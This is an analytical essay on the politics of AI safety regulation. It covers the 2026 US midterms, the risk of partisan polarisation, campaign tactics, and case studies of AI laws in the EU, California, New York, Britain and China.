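Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and many of their candidates had attacked the AI industry. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". He had lost his seat in 2024 after Fairshake spent more than $40 million against him, a defeat that became a famous warning to politicians. His return makes that warning somewhat less convincing. Miller and colleagues describe winners in Texas, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who also campaigned on unease about data centres.

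Democrats would probably have done well even if AI had not been an issue. Trump's approval rating was 38 percent in early exit polls, and roughly six in ten voters said he was a factor in their House vote (CBS News (2026)). Most voters also thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was a mistake (CBS News (2026)). The president's party tends to lose seats in midterms even when the president is more popular than Trump was.

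Many people also opposed data centres without changing how they voted. Most Republicans in the exit polls did not want one nearby, but National Memo's *Poll* (2026) puts the share of Republican voters who chose a Democrat at only about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent in 2024. It also notes that more of Trump's 2024 voters stayed at home than his opponent's. If AI hurt Republicans, it may have done so partly by discouraging their supporters from voting, which a poll of people who voted would miss.

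Researchers writing in The Conversation tried to separate the effect of data centres on voting from that of party loyalty. In their August survey, 48 percent of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Much of that 23-point gap exists because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres (76 percent) than independents (67 percent) or Republicans (52 percent).

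By a rough calculation, party affiliation alone would account for about half the gap. If the sample had equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, which would produce the 65 percent overall opposition that the researchers found, Democrats would make up 39 percent of opponents and Republicans 27 percent. If everyone then backed their own party and independents split evenly, opponents would favour the Democrats by about 12 points.

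The researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, and opponents of data centres were still more likely to favour Democrats. This is the best evidence so far that the issue helped the party, but in their article the researchers don't report how large the remaining difference was or mention adjusting for views on prices, corruption or Trump. An independent who was furious about electricity bills might have blamed both the data centre and the president, and would have voted Democratic even without the data centre.

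The direction of influence is also uncertain, because Democratic candidates spent the summer attacking data centres and some of their supporters may have picked up the opinion from them. The survey measured intentions in August, among adults who may not have voted in November.

Election results could provide a better test. Among districts that voted similarly in 2024, researchers could compare the swing where the Democrat campaigned against data centres with the swing where the Democrat mostly ignored them. They would have to account for candidates choosing the issue where it was already popular. A similar comparison for AI safety would be harder, because few candidates made it as central to their campaigns as Bores did.

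### What the new majorities can do

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These majorities will let them hold hearings and summon company executives without Republican help. Their plans for AI are less settled. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees.

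Passing laws will be harder. Even a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take at least 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, about 31 House Republicans.

Federal preemption, Leading the Future's main goal, would also need 60 Senate votes, including at least 16 from Democrats even if every Republican supported it. In the meantime, states can keep legislating, and starting in January, Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships.

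## Can campaigning make good rules less likely?

Campaigning for AI safety rules can make them less likely. The most serious danger is that AI safety becomes one party's cause. An American law that the president opposes needs votes from both parties, so a campaign that wins over one party but alienates the other could reduce the chance of a law. Critics also fear, with less evidence, that advocates will lose the public's trust, win rules that miss the worst risks, or push companies and governments to race harder.

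### What turns a new issue partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. The parties started out close together, with about three quarters of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Of all the legislators, 65 percent wanted to start regulating at once. But the parties differed over how to regulate, and 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans favored formal government regulation.

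Only about 2 percent of the invited legislators took part, and they did so before ChatGPT was released. The survey is therefore better evidence of how politicians treat an unfamiliar issue than of what they think now.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can make such an issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area they attach it to. The state laws illustrate these triggers.

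| Law | What it required | Main concern in the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents on software that assesses defendants before trial | Transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Job applicants' consent before AI reviews their video interviews | Privacy and transparency | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race where AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Racial bias | A small group of Republicans opposed |
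| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their own pricing systems and report the results | Racial discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause in police and school purchases of facial recognition | Several risks, including bias | Some Republicans in favour |

In Colorado's insurance debate, civil rights and consumer groups opposed the insurance industry, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition. The bill covered schools as well as the police, so it looked less like a familiar fight over crime.

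The Idaho bill won unanimous support after its Republican sponsor dropped a central requirement. He had wanted proof that the software was free of bias, but gave this up when opponents said the bias was speculative. The final law let the public inspect the software without requiring anyone to show that it was fair. An AI safety bill could lose its main requirement in the same way if its sponsors kept the duty to publish test results but gave up the duty to pass the tests.

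Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they can't say how often partisanship stops a bill from passing. Their cases suggest that campaigners should present loss of control as a new problem rather than an extension of an existing partisan dispute, and send academics to explain it. Legislators in both parties ranked academics second among the people they would consult on AI's ethical and social effects.

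### The climate precedent

American opinion on climate change was once about as bipartisan as opinion on AI regulation is now. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

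Several things changed in between. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 turned a general worry into a specific and expensive proposal. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks funded campaigns that cast doubt on the science. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, became the best-known advocate for action. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later studied news coverage of the issue, in which Democratic politicians featured prominently, and argued that Republican voters were partly reacting against those politicians. If they are right, a party can polarise an issue just by promoting it enthusiastically.

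Some Democrats are now taking up AI as a political issue. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of 21 possible presidential candidates, whose mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026. Most of the attention went to data centres and phone bans in schools. The analysis comes from a group that campaigns for technology regulation and has a reason to make the issue look like a vote-winner, but the increase is too large to have been made up.

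Party rivalry has already hurt one strong bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft that a Republican and a Democrat released in June 2026. It would have required frontier developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether a company's safety measures were good enough, as well as whether the company followed them. House Democrats signalled that they would oppose the bill, partly because they didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too, and many people objected that the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years.

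### How far the split has gone

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in June 2025. Over the last two years of that period, the Republican share fell nine points to 50 percent.

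Republicans and Democrats have moved further apart in their views of the companies. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic's gap was one point. Anthropic had publicly refused to let the Trump administration use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which may be why Democrats are now less suspicious of it than of its rivals.

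Support for regulation has moved differently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that between early spring and summer 2026, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans, so the gap between the parties stayed about the same. The gap in opinion on the pace of AI may be less stable. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* put it at 5 points around the start of June, and YouGov found a 12-point gap in July. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in September, though it used a different question and panel.

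Polarisation is a bigger risk for campaigners who want an international treaty than for those who want domestic testing, because Democrats and Republicans disagree about international rules. In May a Fox News poll found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

Observers disagree about whether Congress could pass AI rules soon. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, thinks agreement on federal regulation is almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* notes that Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have led the push for rules. It says 60 Senate votes are probably within reach and Trump's veto is the bigger obstacle. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes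 a large camp of religious and populist sceptics, so campaigners still have Republicans to work with.

None of this shows that campaigners caused the split. Trump embraced the industry for his own reasons, and his supporters may have followed him. An experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) even suggests that political messages about AI can reduce disagreement. In late 2024, some of the 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy saw an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about AI, automation and the economy. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points. The messages mostly moved people away from their earlier views, which brought opinions closer together.

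Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act. But only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition, by about 3 points each. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a campaigner's message, had no significant effect. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared about two months later. More importantly, the statements came from a fictional politician. The climate precedent suggests that voters react to who is speaking, so a speech by Gavin Newsom or Donald Trump could have had the opposite effect.

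### Forecasts that fail

Advocates who predict disasters that don't happen may lose the trust they need for later warnings. Tornado warnings have a similar problem. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms, presumably because fewer people took shelter.

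An advocate whose forecast fails should lose more trust if the forecast was confident. Suppose a listener thinks an advocate and a sceptic are equally likely to be right, and the sceptic sees no chance of catastrophe this decade. If the advocate put the chance at 10 percent and no catastrophe happens, the listener should still give the advocate's view a 47 percent chance of being right (0.9 ÷ 1.9). If the advocate said 90 percent, that falls to 9 percent (0.1 ÷ 1.1). Real listeners are less careful, and many will remember only that someone predicted a catastrophe.

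Extinction warnings are also hard to prove right. Nobody would be left to credit a warning that came true, and if safety work prevents the disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm. Many people remember the Y2K computer bug as a hoax, although programmers spent years fixing it.

Opponents already attack the credibility of people who warn about AI. Basu reports that in September Trump blamed "negative forces" for talking about things that won't happen, and that some of his allies called the warnings a ploy by leading companies to get favourable rules. These attacks don't show that the public has lost trust. Basu also reports that Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate and Trump ally, said Dario Amodei's warning had convinced him to support slower development.

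Fear of losing control of AI has held steady in Ipsos polls since 2023 even though the predicted catastrophe has not happened, which is mildly reassuring. But Ipsos did not ask about trust in the people who warn of the danger, and few predictions with a firm date have reached that date. A pollster could measure any loss of trust directly by asking the same people how much they trust a well-known forecaster before and after a predicted date passes. Until then, advocates would be wise to give probabilities and avoid naming a year unless they can defend it.

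### Radical tactics and radical demands

Some activists hope that an extreme group will make moderate ones look reasonable, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a group whose demands and tactics were each either moderate or radical, then all read the same description of a second, moderate group.

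Radical tactics, such as damaging property or dousing meat trucks with blood, slightly increased support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, average support rose from 69.3 to 73.2, or about 0.14 standard deviations (3.84 ÷ 27.8), and the effect was about the same size in the animal rights experiment. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group. The group that used radical tactics became less popular.

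This is little help to PauseAI, which makes a radical demand but pursues it through letters and lawful protests. The experiments offer no reason to think that calling for a halt to frontier AI makes compulsory audits more popular. A legislator might still see audits as a convenient compromise, but Simpson and colleagues didn't test this theory about bargaining.

PauseAI could instead be the moderate group that benefits from comparison with Stop AI, a separate organisation whose members have been arrested for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office. But the public would have to tell the two apart, which their similar names make harder, and opponents would have every reason to conflate them. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that opponents who link a moderate group to a radical one could weaken or reverse the effect. Their participants also read about one group straight after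 the other, so they were more likely to contrast the groups than people would be in ordinary life.

Other experiments are less encouraging. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results for protests over university catering and fracking. Even in the favourable animal rights experiment, radical tactics won a moderate group some sympathy but had no effect on support for the movement's wider goals. Campaigners for AI rules need public support for the rules themselves, so sympathy for a moderate group would not be enough.

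### Rules that miss the danger

Campaigners can win a law that does little about severe risks. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* explains why limits on data centres may have this problem. Developers can build in another state or, if Congress bans construction nationwide, in another country. They can also improve their algorithms to get more capable models from the computers they already have. AI could therefore become dangerous before a shortage of data centres slows its development.

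Politicians are nonetheless acting on data centres first. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on new data centres above 50 megawatts. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* calls a moratorium proposed in Congress "crude and likely to backfire", but predicts that attacking AI over rising prices will win votes.

Public anger can force a government to act, but it is a poor guide to the details of the rules, as Europe's regulation of genetically modified crops shows. *go mobilize lessons from gm protests for pausing ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the campaign against these crops encouraging because small protests won wide coverage and sudden events helped turn Europe towards regulation. Yet European governments still keep out crops that the EU's own scientific advisers consider safe.

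The experiment by Battiston and colleagues supports the same conclusion. People who read any of the three statements, even the optimistic one, became somewhat more supportive of redistribution, education and constraints on technology companies. Evidently, a general feeling that something should be done about AI doesn't lead people to support the measure that fits their worry.

A weak rule can also protect an industry by making its practices look acceptable. When Illinois passed its law on video interviews, one Democratic legislator objected that notifying applicants would do nothing about discrimination but would make the use of AI look approved. Jacobson and colleagues think some Republicans may support light rules because they protect industry in this way, while some Democrats may support the same rules as a first step towards stricter ones.

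It is harder to tell whether passing badly aimed laws weakens support for better ones. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in spring and summer 2026. Opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points, while the share who wanted more government regulation of AI rose by 2 or 3 points, which could be chance. So opposition to data centres has not displaced support for regulation, but it hasn't noticeably strengthened it either. Few of these people had yet seen a government restrict data centres, so the survey can't show whether such restrictions would make them less interested in regulating AI.

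### Warnings that speed up the race

The people who fear a technology most have sometimes hurried to build it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The warning helped start the American bomb programme, but Germany never came close to building a bomb.

OpenAI began with similar reasoning. *Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?* (Goldberg, 2025) quotes a 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk. Altman thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he proposed a "Manhattan Project for A.I." under a nonprofit that would support aggressive regulation. The company they founded later released ChatGPT and set off the commercial race that worries today's campaigners. This is the best evidence that a warning about AI can backfire badly, although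 Google and others were already investing heavily and might have started the race a few years later.

The argument that safety campaigns alert powerful people to AI's potential has weakened as AI has become famous. In 2015 a persuasive talk about superintelligence might have alerted a billionaire or a general who had never considered it. Governments and investors now hear about AI's power every day from the companies selling it, so a safety campaign adds very little to their awareness, though it can still change what they think they should do about that power.

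Fear of China is the main reason to think that warnings about AI might speed up its development. In a Politico poll, most respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries (Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Their answers fit Holden Karnofsky's fear that warnings about AI would make people want their own country to build it first.

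Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* is more hopeful. It argues that governments become more cautious once a model threatens their own security, as the Trump administration did earlier in 2026. It predicts that China will do the same, citing a Reuters report that Beijing was considering restrictions on advanced models. On this view, vague warnings that AI is powerful encourage a race, but warning that nobody can control a particular system discourages one.

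This creates an awkward choice for campaigners who also want to avoid polarisation. Some of the AI measures that 80,000 Hours expects to appeal to both parties, such as tighter chip export controls and better protection against Chinese theft of models, treat China as the opponent. These may be good policies, but presenting every safety rule as a way to beat China makes it harder to argue later for slowing AI development jointly with it.

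### The case for staying quiet

Insider work avoids most of these dangers. An adviser who helps a Republican committee chair draft an audit requirement gives Democrats nothing to campaign against and makes no public prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The adviser can also make the rule apply to frontier models instead of data centres, and correct a bad clause before anyone has promised voters that they will defend it.

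Working in private also keeps more options open. An insider who gets nowhere can go public later, but a campaigner who has helped make AI a partisan issue can't easily undo it. Partisanship would hurt everyone, including the people who had been making progress in private. Someone who thinks a bipartisan law is still possible therefore has good reason to ask more outspoken groups to be patient.

The main weakness of insider work is that insiders cannot force a rule through when it would cost somebody powerful a lot of money. The American Bail Coalition, a trade association, helped to draft Idaho's transparency law, so the law was not purely a success of patient committee work. The software it covered threatened the business of the coalition's members by helping courts release defendants without bail. Colorado limited facial recognition over the opposition of a young company with little lobbying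 experience. Frontier AI developers are much richer and have learned how to lobby. The licensed audits in the June draft were the sort of provision insiders want, but safety advocates had no way to make either party's leaders accept them. The executive order that Trump signed the same week set up only voluntary evaluations.

Waiting is also risky if dangerous systems are close, and it no longer keeps AI out of party politics. Presidential hopefuls will talk about data centres whether or not safety groups campaign. If the people who worry about loss of control stay silent, others will decide what the parties argue about.

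Private persuasion may be enough for rules that companies can accept, such as requirements to protect their models from theft. A rule that could delay a product needs support from people whom politicians are afraid to disappoint. These could be voters or, as the Idaho case suggests, banks, hospitals and insurers. Such organizations pay for the damage when AI systems break into computer networks, and they have their own lobbyists and Republican allies. Safety campaigners could recruit them without organizing marches.

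## Did the first AI safety laws need broad public support?

The first AI safety laws passed without a mass movement. European officials proposed theirs before most voters had thought much about AI, and California's governor signed a law on frontier models a year after vetoing a stricter bill that was popular in polls. Broad support seems to matter more for how strict a law is, and perhaps for how long it lasts, than for whether it passes. There are only a handful of these laws, though, and none of the democracies that passed them did so against the wishes of most voters.

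### The argument that support must come first

Many campaigners believe they have to win broad support before they can win binding rules. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Binding rules impose costs on powerful firms, which will resist them.
2. Such rules pass and last only if politicians fear voters or trust an elite consensus that the danger is real.
3. Voters and elites both take years to persuade.
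4. Campaigners must therefore build support well before they can expect a law.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and lobbyists decide an issue when the public cares little about it, so American AI policy will favour the industry unless many people mobilise. They also cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a policy change since 1945. This is good evidence that organised groups can change policy, but a group can organise effectively without mobilising the general public.

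The second premise combines three claims. Campaigners might need broad support to pass any binding rule. They might need it mainly afterwards, to stop politicians from repealing the rule or regulators from neglecting it. Or they might need it only to make a rule strict, because companies will tolerate a mild one. A campaigner who believes nothing can pass without broad support has little reason to draft a bill today. One who thinks support affects only strictness should accept a mild law now and try to strengthen it later, although under Wlezien's thermostat model, the mild law could reduce public demand for a stronger one.

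The third premise is doubtful if "support" only means agreeing with a survey question. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey found that most Americans already wanted AI managed carefully, before anyone had run a large campaign on the subject. Making people see AI as a priority is much harder. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

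### Europe began before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a 2017 Eurobarometer survey, 88 percent of respondents had agreed that robots and AI need careful management, but the push for a law came from officials. Ursula von der Leyen promised one in 2019 while seeking the Commission's presidency, and an expert group appointed by the Commission supplied many of the ideas.

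The original proposal for the EU AI Act barely covered general-purpose models. The European Parliament and national governments added duties for them during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's success made those duties the most contested part of the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The final text kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest ones for the most capable models, and Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

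The AI Act is strong evidence that a binding AI law can pass without much public pressure. It is weaker evidence that such a law can pass over the opposition of powerful firms, because most companies with frontier models were American and employed relatively few European voters. Governments that did have a national champion tried to weaken the rules.

Keeping the Act on schedule has also been harder than passing it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, after companies and several governments complained that the technical standards were not ready. The proposal left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so it doesn't show that the EU is giving up on frontier safety. It does suggest that when there was little public demand for a law, officials can postpone it without angering many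 people.

### California vetoed one bill and signed another

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt reasonable safeguards against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have created a state board for frontier models. The legislature passed the bill that August, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) called a feat that had eluded Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

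Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes the two sides. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several technology investors and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, and Anthropic joined them after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions.

Two polls on SB 1047, taken a month apart, produced opposite results. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found that 28 percent of likely voters supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* put support at 62 percent and opposition at 25 percent.

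The first poll's question included a warning that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", but no argument for the bill. In fact, the bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to The American Prospect, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted the result just before the final votes without at first publishing the full poll. The AI Policy Institute wrote its questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and included arguments from both sides. In a Guardian opinion article, supporters of the bill counted six statewide polls that included arguments for and against it, all of which found strong majorities in favour.

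The 62 percent figure is therefore much more credible than the 28 percent. But changing the wording moved support by 34 points, which suggests few Californians had a firm opinion of the bill. Even in the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 48 percent sided with the bill's supporters and 33 percent with its critics after hearing which prominent people and groups were on each side. Newsom had little reason to expect many voters to remember a veto.

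Newsom said the bill regulated models by size instead of by how people used them. Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also argued that it could create a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Many supporters didn't believe him. In a California State Senate press release, Teri Olle, whose group had sponsored the bill, blamed the technology industry's money and influence. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources who supported the bill, guessed that Newsom was repaying wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him fight a recall election in 2021.

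Newsom took little political risk either way. Overriding him would have required 54 Assembly votes, five more than the bill had received, and legislators had not overridden a California governor in more than 40 years. He had also just signed 17 other AI bills, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), so he could still present himself as regulating AI.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report in June 2025 favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener used it to write SB 53. This bill made companies' safety frameworks compulsory, but it had no state board and no ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Wiener also removed the audit requirement before it passed. Anthropic endorsed the bill, though several trade groups still objected. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. TechBriefly (2025)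 quotes him as saying that it protected communities while letting the industry thrive.

The two bills make an unusually good comparison because they had the same author and went to the same governor. National opinion on regulating AI changed little in the year between them, but the second bill was much milder. This suggests that companies' objections to the stricter duties mattered more than the public's support for them. But the expert report also gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign, and an attempt in Washington that summer to block state AI laws may have made signing such a law more attractive to him, as a Democrat considering a run for president.

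### New York and other states

New York went through a similar process with a single bill, the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it by large majorities in June 2025, and supporters cited polls showing that most New Yorkers supported it. The industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. She signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language closer to California's. The agreement dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

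In both states, the legislature passed a stricter bill than the governor would accept. This may be because a governor is easier to lobby than a whole legislature, or because a governor gets the blame if a large employer leaves. Majority support in polls helped the bills pass the legislature but did not save their toughest provisions.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state certify independent evaluators but doesn't require any developer to hire one.

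The Illinois law shows that a state can require companies to go beyond their existing frameworks. It does not show that voters forced companies to accept audits, because opposition to audits had also weakened. Saxena quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, as saying in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported outside audits. Companies may tolerate a rule that seemed strict two years earlier, with or without public pressure.

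A popular AI safety bill failed in Utah. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. The result suggests that defying the White House over AI did not ruin him politically, though voters may have had other reasons to prefer him.

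### The fight over federal preemption

Since 2025 the industry and its allies have tried to replace state AI laws with one light national standard or, failing that, to suspend them. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws would originally have lasted ten years. Its backers shortened it to five and limited it to states that wanted federal broadband grants (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*), but on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

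The vote makes opposition to the moratorium look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he could see it would fail. The opponents included Democrats, Republican governors, consumer groups and senators who wanted to protect children and musicians' copyright. Extinction risk was a minor concern for most of them. They also only had to stop a change, which is easier than making one. Their success shows that a broad coalition can protect state laws, though the same coalition might not be able to agree on a new law.

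Republican leaders considered adding the moratorium to the annual defence bill that November, but failed again. On December 11 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, ordering federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order could not block states. Public opinion did not stop Trump from issuing the order, but the order was weaker than the law Congress had refused to pass.

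States responded to the order in different ways. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the week after the order. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though a technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had asked for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But Colorado retreated from its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC says the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

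Colorado's experience is the clearest sign that passing an AI law does not ensure that it survives. More public support may not have saved this one. Governor Jared Polis had worried about the law since he signed it, and local businesses had complained about the cost of complying. A popular law with an enthusiastic governor might have survived the same lawsuits.

Supporters of preemption then returned to Congress. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered federal safety duties in return for a three-year halt to state laws on how companies develop AI. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups backed the draft, while consumer advocates and the labour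 federation AFL-CIO attacked its limits on state law. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said it could not even serve as a basis for dialogue. Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the halt.

The safety part of the draft became the FRONTIER Act in July, with a narrower block on state rules about transparency, audits and incident reports. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented this "uniform national standard" as a benefit. In November, after the elections, Trahan published a revised outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The main House proposal had gone from suspending state laws to setting a minimum for them in less than six months.

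### Britain has support and no law, and China has rules without elections

British voters are at least as keen on regulation as Americans. In a late 2024 survey of about 3,500 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88 percent thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a harmful AI product. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won a majority large enough to pass such a law easily, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

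Ministers reportedly delayed the bill in early 2025 because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and attract investment. They were also meeting with the AI industry far more often than with safety campaigners. Britain shows that majority support, a government promise and a compliant parliament may not be enough to produce a law. Campaigners who think support must come first could plausibly reply that British voters agree with regulation but don't care enough to punish delay. But European voters probably cared even less when the EU passed its law.

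China has imposed binding rules on AI without competitive elections. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on content and training data, and many have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities have registered hundreds of services. People in China are unusually positive about AI, so public fear of it can't explain the rules. The Communist Party wants to control information and prevent unrest, and officials can enforce its wishes without waiting for a legislature.

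Chinese companies still have some influence. A draft of the 2023 rules would have made providers responsible for the truthfulness of their training data and their models' output. After companies and scholars objected, officials softened these duties and exempted systems that aren't offered to the public. The government wanted a strong AI industry as well as control over it. China's rules also barely address catastrophic risk, and a national framework that does cover loss of control is voluntary. Chinese officials have shown that they can regulate AI without public demand, but they haven't yet shown that they will make companies pay for protection against extinction.

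### Which version of the claim survives

| Case | Public opinion | Organised interests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021–24 | Favourable, low salience | Officials for it; some governments and companies against parts | Binding law, some duties weakened |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Favourable in balanced polls, but soft | Companies divided, most large ones against | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Favourable | Anthropic for it, trade groups against | Signed |
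| RAISE Act, 2025 | Favourable | Industry against | Signed after weakening |
| Senate vote on moratorium, July 2025 | Against blocking states | States, child safety groups and others against industry | State laws protected, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Against blocking states | White House and industry against states | Lawsuits and funding threats |
| United Kingdom, 2024–26 | Strongly favourable, low salience | Industry has much more access to ministers | No bill |
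| China, 2023 | Positive about AI | Party and officials for rules, companies for milder ones | Binding rules, softened |

Governments can pass binding AI safety rules without strong public demand. The EU is the clearest example among democracies, and California passed SB 53 when few voters knew what it contained. Governments might still need the public to be broadly sympathetic. The public was sympathetic in every democracy that passed a law, so these cases can't show what would happen if most voters were hostile. But campaigners in the United States and Europe did not have to spend years creating that sympathy.

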